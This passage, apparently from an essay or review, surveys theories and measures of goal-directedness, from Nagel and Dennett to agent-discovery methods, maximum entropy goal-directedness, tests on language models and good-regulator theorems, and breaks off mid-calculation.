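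### Sommerhoff and Nagel

Later philosophers wanted a definition that did not depend on one kind of device. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) calls their proposals "system-property theory", because they treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has through its present organisation, however that organisation arose. On this view, a system that arose by accident could have a goal, and a weapon could be directed at victims its designer never meant it to hit.

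In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff defined adaptation by what would happen in other circumstances. On his definition, a falcon's turn is adapted to its prey's movement if a different movement would have produced a different turn that would also have led to a catch. This excludes a lucky turn that would have been the same whatever the prey did.

Ernest Nagel described a system by a set of variables that together determine whether it is in a "G-state", meaning a state that has or will lead to some property G. Wright, in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, sets out his definition and criticises it. A system is "directively organised" towards G over some period if it meets two conditions:

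1. It begins the period in a G-state.
2. Whenever one variable changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of its G-state, the other variables change so that it stays in one.

In a heated house, for example, the furnace comes on when the house gets too cold and runs long enough to replace the lost heat. Neither condition refers to a purpose. Nagel also counted the relevant surroundings as part of the system, so on his account a torpedo's target is part of the system.

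### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. It seems to have plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Wright makes a similar objection to the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who counted behaviour as goal-directed if it would end in the same type of event under several sets of conditions. A lump of clay falls on the same spot in still air and in air currents that cancel each other out, so Braithwaite would have to count its fall as goal-directed.

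Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the marble's behaviour is passive, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the moving air supplies the energy, and a soaring hawk may well be looking for food. The source of the energy therefore seems to be the wrong test of whether behaviour is goal-directed.

Nagel's requirement that the variables be non-redundant offers a better reply. A house's heat loss is separate from its furnace, so if someone unplugs the furnace, heat still escapes and nothing makes up for it. The marble has no such separate part. The force that returns it comes from the slope where the push left it, so nobody can disconnect the force from the displacement without replacing the bowl. By this test, the marble and the leaking tank have no goal, while the tank with the float has a very simple one.

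### Goals that do not exist

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty, which Wright reports. A man may grope in the dark for matches that are not there, or look for a unicorn. His behaviour has a goal, but no signals can reach him from something that is not there. The same is true of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the psychologist has stopped supplying food.

This refutes the claim that goal-directed behaviour needs signals from a goal object, but it is a much weaker objection to explanations based on feedback and search. A thermostat set to 30 degrees has that setting even if the furnace is too weak to heat the house above 25. If someone removed the reward from square 6 of the maze without changing the agent's map, the agent would still go there. In both cases, something inside the system specifies the end, and it exists even if the end does not.

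Tugby mentions this reply and objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain representations of their goals. The objection is fair against a theory of all goals, including an amoeba's, but it has less force against a claim about particular machines, because an engineer can point to the part that represents the goal, such as the thermostat's dial or the zero on the map.

### Failure, finks and antidotes

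A system can also fail to reach a goal that exists. A fish caught in a net struggles to get free even if it has no chance, but Nagel's definition counts behaviour as goal-directed only if the system stays in a state that guarantees success. The obvious fix is to define a goal by what the system would do under the right conditions. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. On this definition, the cat is after a mouse because it would catch one if one appeared.

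Tugby argues that this runs into the same trouble as attempts to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, by what would happen in given circumstances. Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample, and each has a counterpart for goals:

- A *fink* removes the disposition just as the test begins. A live wire would carry current if something touched it, unless a device cuts the power at the moment of contact. Likewise, the cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse comes out, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. It was still waiting for a mouse until then.
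- An *antidote* leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Rods of boron can stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium. Misleading shadows might make a bird of prey miss the animals it is trying to kill.
- A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. A tough foam dish would break if someone struck it, but only because the noise would enrage a bystander, who would tear it up. Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and yet it is not crouching there to get cream.

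Adding "if nothing interferes" to the definition does not help much. The list of possible interferences is endless, and if "interference" just means whatever stops the outcome, the definition amounts to saying that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby therefore takes seriously the view that goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems. On this view, the power explains what those systems would do, and no set of statements about what they would do can replace it. He allows that such powers may depend on the system's lower-level powers, and that impossible goals, like the fish's, might still be a problem for the theory.

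The parallel is convincing, but it counts against a definition of "goal", not against mechanistic explanation. Philosophers have no agreed definition of "fragile" in terms of what would happen if something struck the object, but materials scientists can explain why glass breaks using its bonds and surface cracks. Similarly, the equations explain why the tank with the stored total returns to its target, whether or not anyone can define "goal" without exceptions.

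Wright's own main argument is also about meaning. A system could choose its detours with a quantum randomiser and still be persistent, so a statement about its goal cannot mean the same as a statement about deterministic causes. This seems right, but a mechanism can contain a random part, and Wright himself thought that every teleological system anyone finds may well be deterministic.

### Sorting with damaged parts

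Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goal-directed behaviour in a system simple enough that no undiscovered mechanism could explain it. An ordinary sorting program moves the numbers in a list from outside until they are in order. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that followed its own rule, with all the cells acting at once. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, and with its right neighbour if it is larger. In selection sort, each cell's target position starts at the far left. The cell swaps with the one at its target if that one is larger, and otherwise shifts its target one place to the right.

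Arrays of 100 cells in random order sorted themselves completely. Some runs included "frozen" cells to imitate damage. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. With frozen cells, the arrays made fewer errors than the ordinary programs did.

Zhang and colleagues claim that the arrays also did things nobody had written into the code. Some temporarily became less sorted before becoming more sorted, which they call delayed gratification and compare to Romeo's detour. No rule refers to damaged cells, and no step checks whether the array is making progress. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback" and conclude that abilities like these can emerge without being explicitly encoded. They add that there is "no magic", since everything that happens is a consequence of the rules, but they think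 predicting such behaviour often takes concepts other than those that describe the parts.

It is hard to accept that bubble sort involves no feedback. Each cell repeatedly compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places when the order is wrong, which changes what it finds at the next comparison. This is control by error, although each cell corrects only a local error and none measures the order of the whole array.

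The rules also explain why a bubble-sort array with no frozen cells always ends up sorted. Each time two neighbours in the wrong order swap, the number of pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not, falls by exactly one, since no other pair changes its order. That number cannot fall below zero, so the swapping must stop, and it can stop only when every cell is larger than the one on its left. A random array of 100 cells has 2,475 wrong pairs on average and should need that many swaps. Zhang and colleagues' 100 runs averaged 2,448.8 swaps.

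At least some of the backward steps come from how the study measures progress. "Sortedness" is the share of cells larger than the cell on their left, with the first cell always counted as correct. The array 2, 4, 1, 3 scores 75 per cent. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which scores only 50 per cent, but the number of pairs in the wrong order falls from three to two, so by that count the array is closer to being sorted. Sortedness drops here even though there is no frozen cell to go round.

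Zhang and colleagues knew that backward steps alone would prove little, so they checked whether delayed gratification increased with the number of obstacles. Their index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three for bubble sort, rose slightly for insertion sort, and showed no clear trend for selection sort. They concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when there are more defective cells. But the index divides the net gain after a setback by the size of the setback, so a higher value means larger gains relative to the size of the setbacks, not necessarily more setbacks.

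The results for immovable cells are easier to interpret. Bubble-sort cells swap only with their neighbours, so they cannot cross an immovable cell, and the two sides sort themselves separately. This usually leaves an error on each side of the immovable cell. For one randomly placed immovable cell in an array of 100, probability theory predicts 1.90 errors on average, and Zhang and colleagues found 1.91. Selection-sort cells can swap over a distance, so the other cells can sort themselves around the immovable one, which leaves about one error per immovable cell. The averages for one, two and three immovable cells were 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. The rules therefore explain both which arrays can sort around an immovable cell and how many errors remain.

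The other surprise was that when an array mixed cells following different rules, cells with the same rule tended to gather together during sorting, although no cell could detect which rule another followed. All of these mixtures still sorted completely. In mixtures of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours of the same type rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. In control runs where the two "types" followed the same rule, it peaked at 0.65, so the effect is smaller than it first looks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that selection-sort cells cluster because they need fewer swaps to reach their places. When they allowed repeated numbers, so that sorting did not have to break the clusters up, the clusters lasted to the end in the mixtures that included selection sort. They took this as support for their explanation, which is mechanistic.

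A forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, objects that giving each number its own rule creates a different algorithm from the familiar one. The algorithm is different, but it is just as transparent, so it is still a fair test of what mechanism can explain. Rules can together produce a result that appears in none of them, just as the figure of 20 litres appears nowhere in the leaking tank. Zhang and colleagues' argument is stronger on prediction, since few people who read the rules would expect the clusters.

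### What is left of the argument from equifinality

The strong claim that no mechanism can produce equifinality is false. A leaking tank reaches the same final water level from many starting levels, and a maze-solving program also finds another route when something blocks its usual one.

The modest version still holds, because it is consistent with mechanisms producing the convergence. But the explanations of the tank and of bubble sort, like Fisher's of the sex ratio, cover every possible starting state without reference to a purpose, so for these systems a mechanistic explanation does show why different runs converge.

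A defender of the modest version can still point out that the goal applies to more cases than any one of these explanations. "It keeps the tank at 20 litres" is true of many devices with different equations, and "it sorts the array" is true of Zhang and colleagues' mixtures as well as their pure arrays. Someone looking at a long record of swaps might also need to notice that every run ends in order before they would think of counting wrong pairs. Walsh's claim that neither kind of explanation can replace the other without loss is most plausible in cases like these. A general mechanistic explanation is also easier to find for a tank or a maze program, whose rules someone wrote down, than for a trained neural network.

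## The case that goals are attributed by an observer

The description "it keeps the tank at 20 litres" is useful because it applies to many devices whose parts have little in common. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of usefulness the test of having a goal. On his view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

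### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's physical make-up. An observer taking the design stance assumes the system will do what its designer built it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent", works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly.

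People who play chess against a computer take the intentional stance almost without noticing, since the physical stance would mean following the current through millions of transistors. The intentional stance is useless for a falling stone. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*, someone who thinks that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola, and Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict its behaviour about equally well.

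Dennett denied that this makes goals a matter of taste. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But countless other finger movements, by him or by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this miss a real pattern in the world.

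This is very close to the modest version's point about separate causal chains, but Dennett drew a smaller conclusion from it. Any observer can find the pattern, but it is not an additional cause, and no part of the system has to store the goal.

### Projected goals

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha takes seriously the view that people project some goals onto nature. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), he notes that the processes philosophers call goal-directed vary widely. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't explain how a salmon finds its home stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from an early age, to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps we call both the tadpole's development and the salmon's navigation goal-directed only because they remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

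One of Okasha's examples is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. The spider appears to study the terrain before setting off, but experiments suggest that it has no plan and chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. From its behaviour, James would surely have grouped the spider with Romeo, but Okasha thinks that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand.

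A follower of Dennett can accept most of this. If an experimenter arranged the lines so that they led away from the prey, the spider's rule and its supposed goal would predict different moves, and the spider would presumably follow the rule. An observer can therefore detect a projected goal by finding that it fails to predict behaviour in new conditions.

Okasha thinks some talk of goals is more than projection. In his view, goal-directedness in the broad sense, which covers embryos as well as people, is objective only if the systems share some internal feature. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour, like the zero on the maze program's map. He also defends biologists who treat a whole organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce, as long as its traits work together, which they do not always do. For example, a parasite called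 the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. A biologist who treated this ant as a single agent would not understand why it does this. Since most organisms are not divided in this way, Okasha thinks treating them as agents captures "a real pattern in nature".

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and considers two kinds of hypothesis. If the triangle is a "device", it follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and what is now in front of it. With 24 combinations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion possible tables. If the triangle is an "agent", it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and takes the best move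 towards it, apart from some errors.

Let M_d be the probability of the observed path averaged over all the devices, and M_g the probability averaged over all the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The table shows the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g for some of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried. A lower number means a better prediction.

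| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means the triangle's moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The wasteful path also looks like an agent's. The method has only these two options, so the random walk comes out as 92 per cent likely to be a device's, even though neither hypothesis predicts it well.

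The result for the path with the changed target depends on whether the observer chooses to let agents switch goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional switches. When they instead required an agent to keep one goal throughout, the agent's figure rose from 30.3 to 92.1, and the same path looked like a device's. They call the probability subjective for this kind of reason.

The result also depends on how complex a device is allowed to be. The maze program is as mechanical as any table, but this test would probably class it as an agent, because a table of immediate reactions predicts its moves badly. If the observer instead allowed every possible computer program as a device, and gave shorter programs more weight, some of the devices would themselves calculate the best moves towards a goal. The agent hypothesis could then be ahead by at most a fixed amount, however long the observer watched.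 Orseau and colleagues recognise this and suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

A high probability of "agent" therefore means that a goal is a good summary for an observer with limited computing power. It is not evidence that the system lacks a mechanism. Trained networks are well suited to this kind of summary. Orseau and colleagues mention one of the networks in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

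### Whether a system would adapt

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any agent could. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does may therefore count the rock as an agent. On their definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

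Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice underfoot. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, choosing right gives it only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will therefore choose left in order to end up on the right.

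A further experiment can show whether the mouse only wants cheese or likes being on the right. The researcher makes the mouse equally likely to be fed on either side, and then changes the ice. The mouse now has a reason to adapt only if it likes being on the right.

This test is stricter than plasticity and persistence. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. If its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training of a network as an agent, but not the trained network, whose parameters no longer change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness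 from the process that created them.

The grid agent can go round a new wall, but it might fail this test. If an engineer swapped its "up" and "down" commands, it might walk into the wall forever. A network with fixed parameters would still pass if it worked out the new commands from its first few mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues' test seems to depend less on the observer, since it concerns what the system would actually do, but the observer still chooses which variables to include. If someone models the mouse's position and leaves out the cheese, the method will identify position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice.

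### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

If having a goal is a matter of degree, it calls for a measure rather than a yes-or-no test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does.

The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value. The system's policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. The calculation has three steps:

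1. For every average level of utility that some policy could achieve, take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. These policies serve as models of an agent that pursues *U* with anything from very poor to perfect results, and they assume nothing else about it.
2. Score each model π′ by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actions the system really takes.
3. Take the best score and subtract the score of pure chance.

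With *n* actions available at each decision, this gives

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the decisions and the average E is over the system's own behaviour.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it turns towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. In each model, the mouse turns towards the cheese with some probability *q*, so the score is

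0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This is highest when *q* is 0.8, where it equals −0.50. The score for chance is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always turns towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and one that turns at random has a MEG of 0.

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it also scores 0. It finds the cheese half the time, so the best value of *q* is 0.5, and assuming that it wants cheese predicts its turns no better than chance. The measure therefore does not count predictability unrelated to the goal. A mouse that always turns away from the cheese scores the full 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

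In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, and they calculated the MEG of the optimal policy as they enlarged the region. With respect to the reward the policy was optimal for, MEG fell from 37.8 when the region was one square to 18.9 when it was four. More policies do well when a task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The researchers also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the agent. MEG with respect to that function stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better. So the goal that best predicts even an optimal agent may not be the one it was built to pursue.

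MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the later one. By this measure, someone packing for a holiday is at least as strongly directed at having a packed suitcase as at being on the beach.

If an observer treats the marble's direction as a choice between rolling towards the bottom of the bowl and rolling away from it, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. This is a weakness of MEG, which compares the goal only with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical rule. The score therefore depends heavily on what the observer treats as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters, and point out that any system without randomness is maximally directed at its own actions. They also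 warn that the score covers only the situations a system meets, and suggest that researchers might do better by working out a network's algorithm, once interpretability has advanced enough.

### Ability and effort in language models

The mouse that turns the right way 80 per cent of the time may want the cheese as much as any mouse and have a poor sense of smell. Failure can reflect a lack of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

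GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

where the achievable result is the best that a system with the same abilities could average. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if the result is poor.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can take unlimited measurements of any block, but each is off by about 10 per cent, so it needs several. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers, choosing the blocks that would look tallest to someone who made errors of that size. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16 cm, the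 model's GD is 0.5.

Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build them. During building, random actions replaced a fifth of the model's own, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. This tests persistence, since the model has to detect the damage and return to its plan.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close enough to 1, which would mean full use of their abilities, that Everitt and colleagues could not be sure they fell short. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped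 only somewhat. The study tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies.

Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness. That may be too strong, because keeping track of several subtasks at once could itself be an ability that tests of the separate subtasks would not measure. Researchers using the method must also specify the goal in advance, so they cannot use it to find out that a model is pursuing some other goal.

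### Missing cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. MEG therefore gives every mouse a score of 0, which means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in this grid, which makes all of them equally directed at the cheese. But a lack of evidence for the goal doesn't imply that every mouse has it. The case shows more clearly that MEG can miss a goal. A mouse that searches every corner for the missing cheese also scores 0, although it clearly has the goal, like Scheffler's man groping for matches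 that are not there. An experimenter could deal with this by testing the mouse in a grid that does contain cheese.

Suppose a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every route leads to the same end, but the mouse's choices don't affect the outcome. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, MEG is 0, which seems right for convergence without a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how someone models the situation. They are right, because the mouse's choices could matter if utility also depended on how long the mouse took to fall in. They suggest that taking ability into account might help with such cases, but Everitt and colleagues' formula gives zero divided by zero here.

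### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's main conceptual objection concerns what they call granularity. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat later. Adding a condition to any description of a goal gives a slightly different goal, and they see no general way to tell which one a system has.

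Experiments can answer many of these questions. A researcher can swap the cheese for another piece, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. But the list of questions is endless, and some may have no answer, because nothing in the mouse determines whether it wants cheese in general or that brand of cheese. Dennett could accept this easily, since two descriptions that never differ in their predictions describe the same pattern.

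Other agents cause a more practical difficulty. If two mice move at the same moment and each responds to the other, the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but it requires assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Kenton and colleagues' method has a related problem, because it counts a human and a robot with the same goal as a single agent. These are serious limits on the methods, but a quantity can be real even if it is very hard to calculate.

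Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. This seems true, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because speed is also relative to a frame of reference and can still be measured. Once an observer has fixed the variables and the hypotheses, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and a mouse that turns at random will not score 0.69 for cheese however the observer describes it.

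They propose studying how persistent behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents, rather than looking for a goal inside the agent. In support, they cite work on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found brain activity that tracks how far the animal has got through a task. They argue that an animal can keep track of its progress without representing the goal itself.

### Probing raw weights

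Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to show by experiment that networks do not encode their goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds were in different places. They then trained probes to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to multiple realisability, which they think is so extensive here that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They concede that the type of probe may be to blame, but consider this less likely because both types failed.

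Two failed probes are weak evidence, because raw weights are hard to read. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*. With weights of 2 and 3, or −2 and −3, it multiplies by 6. With 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, it multiplies by −6. A linear probe compares a linear combination of the weights with a threshold, so it can't separate the first two networks from the last two, even though the product of the weights distinguishes them. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply, but larger networks have vastly more equivalent arrangements of weights, and 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from.

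The experiment is also only loosely related to goals. A classifier gives one answer and stops, so it has no path to return to after a disturbance. Xu and Rivera (2024), whose mechanistic work Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, trained their classifiers on activations, which is also how researchers usually look for goals in language models.

A simple way to find out which task one of these networks learned is to run it on some points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorts correctly. This would fail only if the same dividing line worked for both tasks, in which case the networks might have learned the same thing. The weights completely determine how the network sorts the points, so if running it reveals the task, the weights contained that information and the probes failed to extract it.

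## Whether reaching goals reliably requires an internal model

A grid agent can reach its goal from every starting square without containing anything that looks like a goal or a map. A fixed, open 15 by 15 grid has 225 × 224 = 50,400 pairs of a starting square and a different goal square. A programmer could store the right first move for each pair in a table of about 13 kilobytes. An agent that looked up its next move in the table at every step would reach any goal from any starting square.

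With walls, the table would be too large to store. If each of the other 223 squares can be open or blocked, every pair has 2²²³ possible layouts, or about 10⁶⁷, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. An agent that finds its way through nearly all of these layouts must therefore compute its moves by a procedure far more compact than the table.

That procedure doesn't have to involve searching a map. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall will find the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, and it only has to detect the wall beside it. The *Portia* spider seems to make its detours with a similarly simple rule. But a wall-follower's routes can be very long, so taking efficient routes is better evidence that an agent has a map than just reaching the goal.

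### Xu's conjectures

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu asked what this kind of behaviour implies about an agent's internals. In his terms, an agent is behaviourally goal-directed to the extent that a goal helps to predict what it does, which is roughly Dennett's test. It is mechanistically goal-directed if an observer can separate its internals into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The maze program meets this second definition, since its goal is the zero on its map and its optimisation process is the procedure that numbers the squares.

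Xu's main conjecture is that agents with the first property also have the second. He divides it into two parts:

- An agent that tends to achieve its goal contains explicit optimisation. If it achieves the goal efficiently, it does a lot of optimisation, and if it does so reliably, the optimising mechanism is robust.
- An agent whose apparent goal comes from a narrow range of likely goals represents that goal explicitly. If the goal carries over well to new situations, it involves high-level concepts, and if it is large in scale and long-term, it is simple.

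He expected these to hold only under assumptions such as a complicated goal and a diverse environment, and left open whether a "grab-bag" of heuristics could do as well. His example is a maze-solver that might use either good heuristics or depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before trying another. A co-author of a literature review that Xu drew on objected that two such solvers would behave alike only in the mazes someone had tried. The commenter added that if they behaved alike in every possible maze, the difference inside them would be irrelevant.

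The first point is a good reason to test agents in unfamiliar mazes. The second is too strong, because the difference matters to anyone who wants to change the agent. Moving the zero on a map redirects the maze program completely, while a collection of heuristics may have no single part that can be changed to the same effect.

### Good regulators

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator sees the complete state of a system and takes an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. The proof is short:

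1. If a regulator produced different outcomes in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of them was more common overall.
2. A good regulator therefore produces one outcome in each state. If it uses several actions to do so, all but one are unnecessary.
3. The simplest good regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state.

Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only the simplest good regulators, although Conant and Ashby's title claims it covers every one. A more serious weakness is that the mapping can be trivial, as Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose a shut window keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather. The best regulator always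 keeps it shut, so its "model" of the weather is a constant. A regulator that burned the house down every time would also count as good, because the outcome would be perfectly predictable. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which agents with limited senses and a memory do not have, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) observes.

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) applies to a controller that must completely remove an error while a disturbance continues, even if the system it controls differs slightly from its design. Such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The simplest case is the stored total that cancelled the pump's steady draw. It stays the same until corrected, so it reproduces a constant disturbance. If the draw rose and fell in a regular cycle, the controller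 would need an oscillator with the same period.

The internal model principle was originally a result about linear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind this line of work and describes the principle as giving sufficient conditions for internal models in certain classes of regulation problem. A controller that can tolerate a small error doesn't need an internal model of the disturbance. Such a model reproduces the disturbance but need not predict the effects of the controller's own actions, so it is not a world model.

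### Beliefs that an observer can always attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers these cases with hardly any assumptions, because an observer supplies the model.

The observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each agent state, the observer then attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in this set.

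One example is a thermostat that switches the heating on at 20 degrees or below and off at 23 or above, in a room that warms or cools by one degree a minute. Once it is running, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees whenever the heating is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 22 degrees while the heating is on, and that it revises this belief when a reading of 23 switches the heating off. The revisions always fit the readings, because the system stays within these combinations of heating state and temperature.

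The attributed belief may be trivial. Kenton and colleagues' rock has only one relevant state, so the only belief an observer can attribute to it is that the pipe is in a state where the rock blocks it. Observers with different ideas of success may also attribute different beliefs to the same system. Virgo and colleagues take this point from Dennett and agree with him that the patterns behind an interpretation are real. Their theorem guarantees that any successful regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs, but it gives an interpretability researcher no reason to expect a map inside the regulator.

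### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt require much more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their agent must choose well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, including fixing or shifting the value of any variable and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt prove that if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices determine a causal model of how all the variables that affect its success influence one another.

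The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and that someone with control of the weather announces that they will make it rain on a certain share of days and leave the rest to nature. If the agent starts carrying an umbrella when this share passes 37.5 per cent, the natural chance of rain *p* must satisfy

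0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5

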